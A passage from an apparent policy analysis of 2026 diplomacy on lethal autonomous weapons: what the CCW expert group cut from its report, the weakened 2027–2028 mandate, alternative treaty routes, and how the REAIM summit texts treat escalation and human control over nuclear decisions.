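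These limits apply only to weapons that count as LAWS. Hours before the report was adopted, In den Bosch read out an agreed understanding of the characterisation. It is based on what a system can do, and the group had rejected proposals to define it by the system's purpose or primary function. That favours a wide scope, so a navy can't exempt a boat by explaining that its autonomous mode is only a backup.

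He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves, such as one particular formation. A weapon that is given only a class of targets and selects among them still falls within the text. The text would therefore cover a boat programmed to fire on anything that fires first, but might not cover one sent against a flotilla that an officer has identified.

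### What survived the last session

Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group during the final session to keep both the rule that only a human may change the target and mission parameters and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Türkiye's statement shows that the rule on parameters was still in the draft, as paragraph 36(d), on the afternoon of 4 September. It was gone by the time the group adopted its report. Norway told the preparatory committee that requirements for human authorisation of material changes to "mission and target parameters" had not matured in time, and France listed the same limit among the missing elements.

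It is harder to tell from the speeches whether the other two survived. None of the delegations that listed the losses mentioned the limits on duration and area or the deactivation clause, which suggests that both remain in some form. Norway said the report sets out "a number of basic measures" for keeping control, but did not name them. However, Panama regretted the loss of operational guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and the ICRC complained that the report mostly recalls general principles instead of giving such guidance.

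Other losses bear on accidents too:

- Brazil, Ireland and Norway all regretted that the report no longer refers to predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway and Cuba added explainability.
- The ICRC said that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support but was not in the final text. Brazil described the missing rule as a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.
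- Ireland noted the removal of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews after a system has been modified.
- References to the design and development of the weapons went as well, according to Human Rights Watch's account as IANS relayed it.
- Human Rights Watch also said that the group had narrowed the legal framework from international law in general to humanitarian law. In den Bosch gave the wording as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is a little wider but still gives less room to human rights law in policing or peacetime.

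The words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability" were in the rolling text of 5 June 2026 but not in the December 2025 draft, so Brazil was overstating when it said they had been in every earlier version. The older text covered their substance in its ban on LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and in its duty to test systems so that people understand what they can do.

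The loss of predictability is probably the most serious of these for escalation. A weapon can comply with every rule on civilians and still behave unpredictably around another navy's ships, and a predictability requirement would at least have given a ministry a reason to test for that. Dropping design and development also matters, because engineers settle the most dangerous features early. A commander who receives boats built to return fire within a second can choose where to send them but may not be able to slow their response. The report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances, and a state that took this seriously would have to do much of the same testing.

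### Who wanted the cuts

On 3 September, agreement looked close. Canada and South Korea were ready to accept the chair's revised draft unchanged, and France said it could live with it. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for going forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Belgium said any further changes should strengthen the text. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction but wanted more work on passages it had not had time to study. The United States found the overall approach balanced and said the remaining work was mainly to get the law right.

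By the next day, Reuters was reporting that opposition from the US and Russia had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). That afternoon, In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and asked delegates to return at 7.30 pm.

The fullest account of the closed-door talks comes from the Washington Post, as summarised by IANS. Citing documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the talks, the Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the report on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number in many other delegations. They removed the provision on ethics and the requirement that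 the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. According to the Post, they also removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

That last item is puzzling because a weapon would hardly count as a LAWS if a person checked every target before it attacked. The December draft called for states to have a human assess the legal obligations that arise when a system identifies, selects and engages targets. The Post may have been describing a later version of that clause.

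Other evidence, which doesn't depend on the Post's sources, supports its account. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States for weakening provisions that other governments widely supported. Austria spoke of deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, though it didn't name them. But the two governments didn't make every cut. In den Bosch himself took out the paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons on 3 September, which Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already bind states. The limit to objects that are military by nature was already gone by July, well before the last session.

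Most of the governments that had warned against diluting the report accepted the diluted version. Under the consensus rule, the likely alternative was no report at all, and several immediately said they wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged the text a sufficient foundation, though it did not reflect all the progress made. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that the Review Conference that November asked states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The deleted clauses may therefore come back.

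### The reasons these states give

The American case is mainly legal. On 3 September the US delegate said that the text must state legal principles correctly and make clear where it goes beyond the law. He added that the states present are parties to different treaties. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which the text omits, may be an example. Brazil regards the ban as existing law, but its clearest source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has never ratified.

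The words "predictable" and "reliable" are also a problem. As In den Bosch acknowledged, some delegations did not see the terms in that paragraph as agreed terms of humanitarian law, or as having a shared meaning. The objection has some force, because nobody in Geneva had settled whether a reliable weapon errs once in a hundred engagements or once in a million. A lawyer asked to certify a weapon as reliable would have no agreed error rate to apply.

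The United States had made a related argument about control at the March 2026 session, where it proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that the phrase would not protect civilians. Opponents of "human control" argued that the term is not part of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, regardless of the wording of older treaties. The final report keeps both control and human judgement, and the United States has since praised that passage as a critical advance.

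These reasons explain a demand for careful wording better than a demand for deletion. The group could have kept predictability as good practice and clearly marked it as going beyond the law, roughly as the American delegate had asked. Washington also cited a lack of time. It told the preparatory committee that the group had needed longer to agree on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified systems, and it asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings. Neither the United States nor Russia explained there why predictability had to be removed, and neither answered the Post's questions.

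Russia objects to new rules in principle. It wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, so it has reason to oppose a list of specific measures even when every measure is sensible.

Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that other sceptics may share. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I either, and it said for the record that words such as "must" reflect only duties a state already has. In its view, control and human judgement do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data. India, which supported the report, warned against stigmatising the technology and said that states face different security conditions.

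### Did anyone raise escalation?

Pakistan has argued in the group for years that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for war and unsettle regional stability, and its 2023 proposal for a legal instrument made this security case along with the humanitarian one. The December 2025 draft contains none of this language. Pakistan has an obvious interest in the question, since it faces a larger nuclear-armed neighbour that is also developing autonomous weapons, but that has no bearing on whether its argument is sound.

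Later papers mostly dealt with other subjects. The 2026 documents listed by UNODA include working papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association, a non-governmental group. The ICRC's paper is about civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers. Judging by the titles that Reaching Critical Will lists, the 2025 paper closest to the subject was Brazil's on confidence-building measures.

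The idea of confidence-building has now come up again, this time from the United States, which suggested to the preparatory committee that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. It called such exchanges a "confidence building and transparency measure". Two navies might avoid the flare incident if they used these exchanges to explain what makes their uncrewed boats fire. But the proposal covers legal compliance, and a navy could describe its legal reviews in full without revealing how long its boats wait before they shoot back.

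## Could a CCW instrument reduce the risk of war between major powers?

The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without launching treaty negotiations. The parties instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, according to Anews, but the parties would still have to agree to one. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

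Even a binding protocol would not address most of the ways major powers might go to war unintentionally, because the law it would build on governs attacks and the Convention covers only conventional weapons. A protocol could still reduce the number of mistaken shots and the damage each one does, if the states with the largest forces accepted it.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for much more, namely three negotiating sessions in 2027, 25 days in all, and a draft protocol in time for that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They proposed no specific prohibitions and meant to start from the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's work had grown from 42 countries,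 for which Brazil spoke in September 2025, to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitor linked to the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conference's last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, so his judgements about blame need some caution. His account of the sequence of drafts is easier to trust, because he quotes the wording and any delegate who was there could correct him.

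| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
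| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock draft. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold's headline also blames the United States, and he describes both countries gradually weakening the text, but in his account of the final hours only Russia refuses.

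Other accounts assign the blame differently. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, listed the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding rules that about 100 states wanted. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) attributed the deadlock mainly to the same three governments. It also reported that states had agreed to open formal negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with the effort to remove the word "negotiate". American opposition to a binding mandate is well documented. The claim that Russia alone held out at the end comes from one treaty advocate,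 who relied on what he heard from others.

The change of verb may matter less than the headlines suggest. The group's 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022), and its 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group has therefore moved from measures to elements and now to an instrument. Diplomats also use "elaborate" for drafting treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and states adopted that convention in 2024.

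The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" and of any presumption in favour of a protocol matters more. If the group has a good draft in 2028, a government that dislikes it can accept it as an instrument, insist that it be voluntary, and point out that nobody promised it would be binding.

### One objection among 128 parties

On Monday 16 November, before any discussion of substance, Russia used the consensus rule to block the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Proceedings stopped before noon, and six hours later Thoni was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged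 use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

The tactic was not new. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), written for a disarmament campaign group, reported that Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure in November 2024 unless the meeting restricted observers, so the parties met informally. Nakamitsu said procedural disputes in 2026 had also prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the Convention's existing rules.

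The consensus rule favours the side that loses less if talks fail. If the parties had not reached agreement in November, the expert group would have had no new mandate, which would have hurt the states that want a treaty far more than those content with existing law. By two in the morning the majority was therefore mostly making concessions without getting any in return. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London whom Løvold quotes, said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

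Still, the objectors don't have all the leverage. Russia told the September preparatory committee that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia therefore has a reason to keep the Geneva talks alive, and its opponents can threaten to leave. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that In den Bosch had warned in March that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. That threat may help explain why Russia accepted the word "instrument".

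The majority could also try the Article 8 route, which needs no consensus to convene a conference. According to Stop Killer Robots, 66 parties had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, one more than that route requires. But those parties may not all be willing to override Washington and Moscow. France, for example, told the preparatory committee that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work for one that everyone supported. Panama was willing to explore Article 8.

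There is a serious case for consensus as a way to reduce the risk of war between major powers. A modest rule that Washington, Moscow and Beijing all follow would help more in a Taiwan Strait crisis than a strict one that none of them accepts. South Korea made a similar argument in September when it asked for all major states to stay in the process. But consensus also lets these governments keep any rule too modest to change their plans.

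### Does existing law already do the job?

Russia holds that existing law has no gap that requires a new rule, and sees no case for preventive bans on weapons that may reduce the harm of war. The American position partly overlaps with Russia's. The United States wants the group to clarify how the existing rules apply and what measures would help states obey them, and it proposed specialised legal and technical subgroups for this work. Unlike Russia, it also spoke of developing "an instrument".

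The ICRC accepts that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but does not think this is enough, because the law's duties fall on people. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". Without that knowledge, they cannot weigh the harm against the gain. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

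Russia could answer that using a weapon in that way is already unlawful, so a ban would add nothing. That is a fair point about the worst cases, but it is weaker for ordinary ones, where competent legal advisers may disagree about how much a commander must know before sending out a weapon that picks its own targets. Austria told the preparatory committee that it wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches" for this reason.

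The ICRC also cites the ban on blinding lasers and argues that states should act just as early on autonomous weapons, because wide deployment would make the risks to civilians and to "global security" much harder to contain. The comparison makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is, since few armies had much need of a laser designed to blind, whereas many want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. The ICRC's own paper also describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and spreading fast, so it is probably too late for a purely preventive ban.

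Most of this dispute is about civilians, but part of it bears on escalation. If two navies interpret the same law differently, one may regard an autonomous patrol as routine while the other sees it as reckless or as preparation to attack. An agreed interpretation would remove one source of that misunderstanding, but it would not reassure a rival that understands the rules and still fears the patrol.

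### What rules on attacks would not reach

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS opens with a bracketed phrase, which states had not yet agreed on, tying the elements to "the scope of the application of the CCW". The Convention applies in armed conflict and occupation, so an instrument with that scope would not cover two fleets in a disputed strait before the first shot.

| Situation | Would an instrument on LAWS apply? |
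|---|---|
| Armed uncrewed boats patrol close to a rival's fleet in peacetime | Not to the patrol itself, though rules on testing, legal review and training would shape the boats |
| A boat mistakes a flare for a shot and fires | Probably, from the moment it fires |
| An autonomous weapon destroys an early-warning radar during a war | Yes, and the strike could be lawful |
| A chatbot writes a false intelligence report about a ship | No, because the software does not use force |
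| Software interprets missile-warning data | No, for the same reason |
| A government decides whether to launch nuclear weapons | No, because the Convention covers conventional weapons |

The ICRC and many lawyers hold that any use of armed force between states brings humanitarian law into effect, so the boat's first shot in the flare example would fall under it. But whether an attack is lawful depends on what the people responsible could reasonably have known and done. If the navy tested the boat properly and set sensible limits, the shot may be an honest mistake that breaks no rule of humanitarian law, yet it might still start a war.

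The radar is a harder case because a protocol could in principle protect it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even where they are military objectives, if the attack could release forces that would kill many civilians. CCW negotiators could apply the same reasoning and forbid autonomous weapons from striking nuclear warning radars, command posts or missile launchers, because the consequences might reach far beyond the target.

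The December draft contains no such rule, and governments would have reasons to refuse one. A state would have to say which sites serve its nuclear forces, giving its rival a list of targets. A state might also place ordinary air defences beside a protected radar to shield the defences. Crewed aircraft could still bomb the radar, with much the same effect on the government that relied on it.

A CCW instrument would not bind North Korea, which is not a party to the Convention and boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system in the week before the conference.

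### What an instrument could still prevent

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German researchers, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that opposing autonomous systems could interact in untested ways and escalate before people could intervene. They wanted states to restrict the weapons for this reason as well as humanitarian ones. On this view, a rule that keeps a human involved would help prevent escalation between two governments as well as protect civilians near the target.

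A simple model shows where such a rule would help. Let N be the number of close encounters between two navies' autonomous boats each year, q₁ and q₂ the chance that each side's boat wrongly opens fire in an encounter, and s the chance that a mistaken shot grows into serious fighting. Then, for small error rates:

Expected outbreaks of serious fighting per year = N × (q₁ + q₂) × s

In an example with invented figures, two navies' boats meet 2,000 times a year, each side mistakenly fires in one encounter in 1,000, and one mistaken shot in fifty leads to serious fighting. There would be four mistaken shots a year and serious fighting about once every 12 years. If a protocol led both navies to cut their error rates tenfold, serious fighting would occur about once every 125 years. If only one navy did so, it would occur about once every 23 years, because the other navy's boats would still make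 almost all the mistakes.

Rules on testing, training and understandable controls affect q. Limits on a swarm also affect s. If each boat may fire once and must then wait for a person's approval, a mistake may sink one ship instead of a dozen, and a minister who has lost a dozen ships will find it much harder to accept an apology. The limits on duration, area and number of engagements, which seem to have survived the September cuts in some form, are therefore the most useful part of the group's work for limiting escalation.

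A protocol could also increase the risk by raising N. If governments came to regard approved autonomous weapons as safe and respectable, they might send more of them on more patrols. If both navies halved their error rates but encounters doubled, the risk would be unchanged. Nobody yet knows how large this effect would be, and it is no reason to prefer unreliable weapons, but a lower error rate does not necessarily mean a lower risk of war.

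The agreed characterisation of LAWS may be useful outside the Convention. American and Chinese officers would need to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon before they could tell each other when one was operating. In September the expert group adopted a description by consensus, with the United States, Russia and China taking part. The ICRC (2026) had called the earlier July wording essential and warned states not to narrow it. A poor shared definition can also do harm. Austria cautioned in 2025 that adopting a weak definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries", as Varella reported, while the United States was confident that the group could have both quality and consensus.

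The 2027–2028 talks may bring a practical benefit before they produce a text. India asked the preparatory committee for a forum where states could discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home, an idea similar to the voluntary exchanges the United States proposed. Both countries have nuclear weapons and oppose hurrying into a treaty.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents that would apply more directly to encounters at sea. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set out how warships and aircraft should behave near one another and gave the two navies a regular channel for complaints. The 1972 agreement did not limit weapons, and it applied in peacetime, when the boats in the strait would be most likely to meet. In the model above,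 an autonomous incidents agreement would mainly affect s, by helping one government convince the other that a shot was a mistake. States could adopt both kinds of agreement, but if the aim is to avoid war between major powers, the incidents agreement would address more of the problem and need far fewer signatures.

### Treaties that no single state can veto

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times reported that 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution builds on earlier ones, including one the Assembly passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, which led to informal consultations in New York the following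 May.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so its members could open treaty negotiations over any state's objections. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined it in 2020, the United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia stayed out. An Assembly process also produced the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

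A General Assembly treaty could cover more than a CCW protocol, because its drafters would not be limited to conventional weapons or armed conflict. They could also write rules for peacetime patrols or for software that advises commanders. But four of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against even the call for negotiations, and China abstained. If the same governments stayed out of the treaty, it would not change either error rate in an American–Chinese or American–Russian encounter.

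China's position is the hardest to predict. It told the preparatory committee that it supports continuing to develop rules within the Convention, and it wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2022 China proposed prohibiting only systems that meet several criteria together, including that nobody can switch them off and that they learn beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so Beijing could support a treaty on those terms without giving up much.

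States could also negotiate entirely outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to look beyond the CCW.

Such a treaty might still influence governments that refuse it. After the mine ban, many arms makers stopped producing mines, and the United States restricted its use of them for long periods without joining. Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise, because a drone looks the same whether a pilot or its software chose the target. The treaty could affect allies more concretely. France and Germany were among the states that submitted a joint paper to the CCW (2025) supporting negotiations based on the group's text. If they accepted strict rules and the United States did not, commanders in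 a joint operation would have to work out whose boats could patrol where, and on what settings. That might slow the operation, which some would see as a benefit and others as a weakness an enemy could exploit.

Pakistan also backed the paper, but its main rival is India, which told the preparatory committee that states must avoid "parallel mandates" or a parallel set of rules. A treaty that bound only Pakistan would restrict one side in any encounter between them, and Pakistan's generals would be aware of that. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have already left a humanitarian treaty, the mine ban, out of a similar fear. They withdrew because Russia, which never joined it, had become too threatening.

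## What have the REAIM summits said about escalation and nuclear weapons?

Governments at all three REAIM summits named escalation as a risk of military AI, but only the 2024 text from Seoul mentions nuclear weapons. The 2026 text agreed in A Coruña omits the Seoul text's sentence on human control over nuclear decisions and its references to weapons of mass destruction and to a lower threshold for conflict. The proposed remedies expanded, however, and by 2026 governments were inviting one another to consider crisis-communication arrangements.

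The REAIM summit in The Hague produced the *REAIM Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), the Seoul summit produced the *Blueprint for Action* (REAIM, 2024), and the A Coruña summit produced the *Pathways to Action*.

| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | "unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force" | "arms race, miscalculation, escalation" | "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" |
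| Threshold for conflict | Nothing | "lowering threshold of conflict" | Nothing |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | AI should not "contribute to the proliferation" of them | Nothing |
| Nuclear decisions | Nothing | "human control and involvement" | Nothing |
| Human role in general | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision-support systems "should support, not replace" human judgement |
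| Steps between rivals | Exchange of good practices | Confidence-building and "appropriate risk reduction measures" | The same kind of measures in more detail, including crisis communication |

### From a worry to a list of measures

In The Hague, governments listed escalation in the preamble among "concerns worldwide" about military AI, but none of the 25 numbered paragraphs mentions it. They did acknowledge the pressure behind it, agreeing that a state that adopts AI too slowly may face "a military disadvantage", while one that adopts it before enough testing may cause "inadvertent harm".

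Of the three texts, Seoul's describes the danger most strongly. The endorsing states recognised that AI can bring "risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict". The last risk differs from the others because it covers a deliberate choice to go to war. A government might, for example, send uncrewed aircraft on a raid for which it would never risk pilots. Lin-Greenberg's war games give some reason to expect a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, but a government that knows this may also send drones more readily.

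In A Coruña, governments recognised only the need for "enhanced shared understandings" of risks, including escalation. Their text no longer mentions the arms race, the threshold for conflict or "stability", a word that appears in both earlier texts. It adds loss of control to the list of risks but does not define it.

Paragraph 23 of the Pathways invites states to take voluntary confidence-building measures against "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation". It suggests sharing national policies and methods for legal review, holding joint table-top exercises, visiting one another's facilities, and "considering crisis-communication arrangements to reduce risks of potential unintended escalation".

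Such an arrangement would help after a mistaken shot like the patrol boat's, a case the CCW draft does not provide for. But the Pathways only ask states to consider it, and a hotline needs both governments to take part. Greece and Türkiye are the clearest pair of rivals on the list of endorsers that Spain's foreign ministry later published. They came close to fighting over two uninhabited islets in 1996, and NATO has already helped them set up a hotline. Pakistan is on the list without India, Ukraine without Russia, and Japan and South Korea without China or North Korea.

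### Human control, judgement and involvement

The phrase "human control" appears only in the Seoul text. In The Hague, governments called for "human oversight" and sensibly added that it must take account of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer who has twenty seconds for each building on a target list faces that limitation. In Seoul, governments called for "appropriate human involvement", including measures relating to "human judgement and control over the use of force", and agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine.

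By 2026 this passage no longer included the word "control". It called for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, depending on factors such as the operational context, the function of the system, and the training and fatigue of its users. The American proposal in Geneva a month later would also have dropped "human control", though the resemblance may be a coincidence, since Washington did not endorse the Pathways.

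The A Coruña text covers software that the CCW group leaves out. Its rule that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, bears directly on the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship that spring. The Pathways also call for training before operational use, audit trails and incident reporting. An audit trail might have shown the officers planning the boarding where the report came from. But the report passed through an analyst, so the American military could argue that people exercised judgement throughout.

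### The Seoul sentence

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, governments call it "especially crucial" to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's own decisions on using nuclear weapons. The sentence's final clause makes this "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which lets a state that wants to abolish nuclear weapons endorse a rule about how other states use them.

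"Informing" is the most important word, because it extends the sentence beyond the launch decision to software that interprets satellite warnings or drafts options for a president, provided the software's role is "critical", a term nobody defined. A classifier that issues the first missile warning is surely critical, but a ministry could argue that a program that filters sensor noise two steps earlier is not.

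"Control and involvement" also requires more than a person's presence. An officer who passes on every alarm is involved but controls nothing. To give the officer control, a government would have to provide time and an independent source of information, as Petrov had with his ground radar. The Blueprint does not explain how to do this. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, treated the sentence on control and involvement as a possible basis for a norm but criticized the lack of guidance on implementation throughout the Blueprint.

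Press reports made the Blueprint's nuclear sentence sound broader and firmer than it is. An AFP story carried by Fortune (2024) replaced the middle with an ellipsis, so that human control seemed to extend to "all actions" concerning nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". The Blueprint does not exclude AI from the process, and no state in it writes "we will". It opens by inviting all stakeholders to affirm, recognise and stress a series of points, and the nuclear sentence ends one of them. An endorsing government has agreed that human control is especially crucial, which is slightly weaker than promising to maintain it.

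### Where the sentence came from

It is unclear who proposed the sentence. In the first half of 2024 the organisers held regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online event for Europe and North America. South Korea hosted the summit with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), on 9 and 10 September participants discussed AI and weapons of mass destruction in the first plenary session, ministers and officials from over 90 states set out their national views at a round table, and the closing session endorsed the Blueprint immediately afterwards. That timetable left little time to negotiate the wording, so governments had probably settled most of the text in advance.

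A better clue is the wording, which is almost identical to that of a joint commitment on nuclear decisions that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Seoul text therefore seems to have taken three nuclear powers' description of their own policy and invited other countries to endorse it. This made the text easy for those three to accept, but it gave any government that suspected the summits of being a Western project a reason to be wary, even if it agreed with the principle.

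### Did the sentence keep China out?

China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague but not the Blueprint in Seoul, where it sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. States had added passages on weapons of mass destruction and nuclear decisions to the Blueprint. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, a Reuters report by Lee, lists these passages among the new details.

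Beijing has not publicly linked its refusal to either passage. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP. The next day a spokesperson set out China's principles for governing AI and said that it would remain "open and constructive", but she gave no reason for the refusal and did not mention nuclear weapons, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). The state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped" the matter and also gave no reason.

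The evidence for a connection is circumstantial. GZERO Media recalled that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Tarun Chhabra, an official on the US National Security Council, had said that summer that all countries should commit to keeping autonomous systems out of launch decisions. China was resisting that request in direct talks, so it had little reason to agree to it in a summit document.

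But China may have had other reasons to reject the document as a whole. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that some observers suspected China of wanting no restraint on its military AI while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. It also noted that China prefers frameworks led by the United Nations to those it regards as Western. Around thirty other governments that attended, including India and Israel, also did not endorse the document.

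Later events further weaken the nuclear explanation. Two months after Seoul, Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing could accept the core of the idea. Their affirmation did not mention the actions that inform such a decision, so the broader Seoul wording may still have been a problem. Then in 2026 China declined to endorse the Pathways, which do not mention nuclear weapons. This isn't conclusive, because the United States also stayed out that year, which made it diplomatically easier for China to do the same. But the nuclear sentence cannot be the whole explanation for China's record.

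Escalation does not seem to have been the difficulty. Ma told the Seoul summit that countries, "especially the major powers", should respect one another's security concerns, avoid "misperception and miscalculation" and prevent an arms race. The Blueprint's list of risks includes two of the same dangers. Chinese researchers have also continued to take part in the summits. At Seoul, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy ran a session on military AI with participants from UNIDIR, American University and the AI company Anthropic (CISS, 2024). In A Coruña, its representatives discussed confidence-building measures with UNIDIR, including the centre's unofficial dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

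### What the expert commission proposed

At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government announced a Global Commission, usually called GC REAIM, to clarify what counts as military AI and how states can develop and use it responsibly (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies serves as its secretariat (HCSS, 2024). The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, in time to influence the A Coruña text.

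Its most important proposal for strategic stability was a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) lists this as one of five core recommendations, along with a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. In RSIS's reading, states left these three out of the Pathways and included only the other two, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility.

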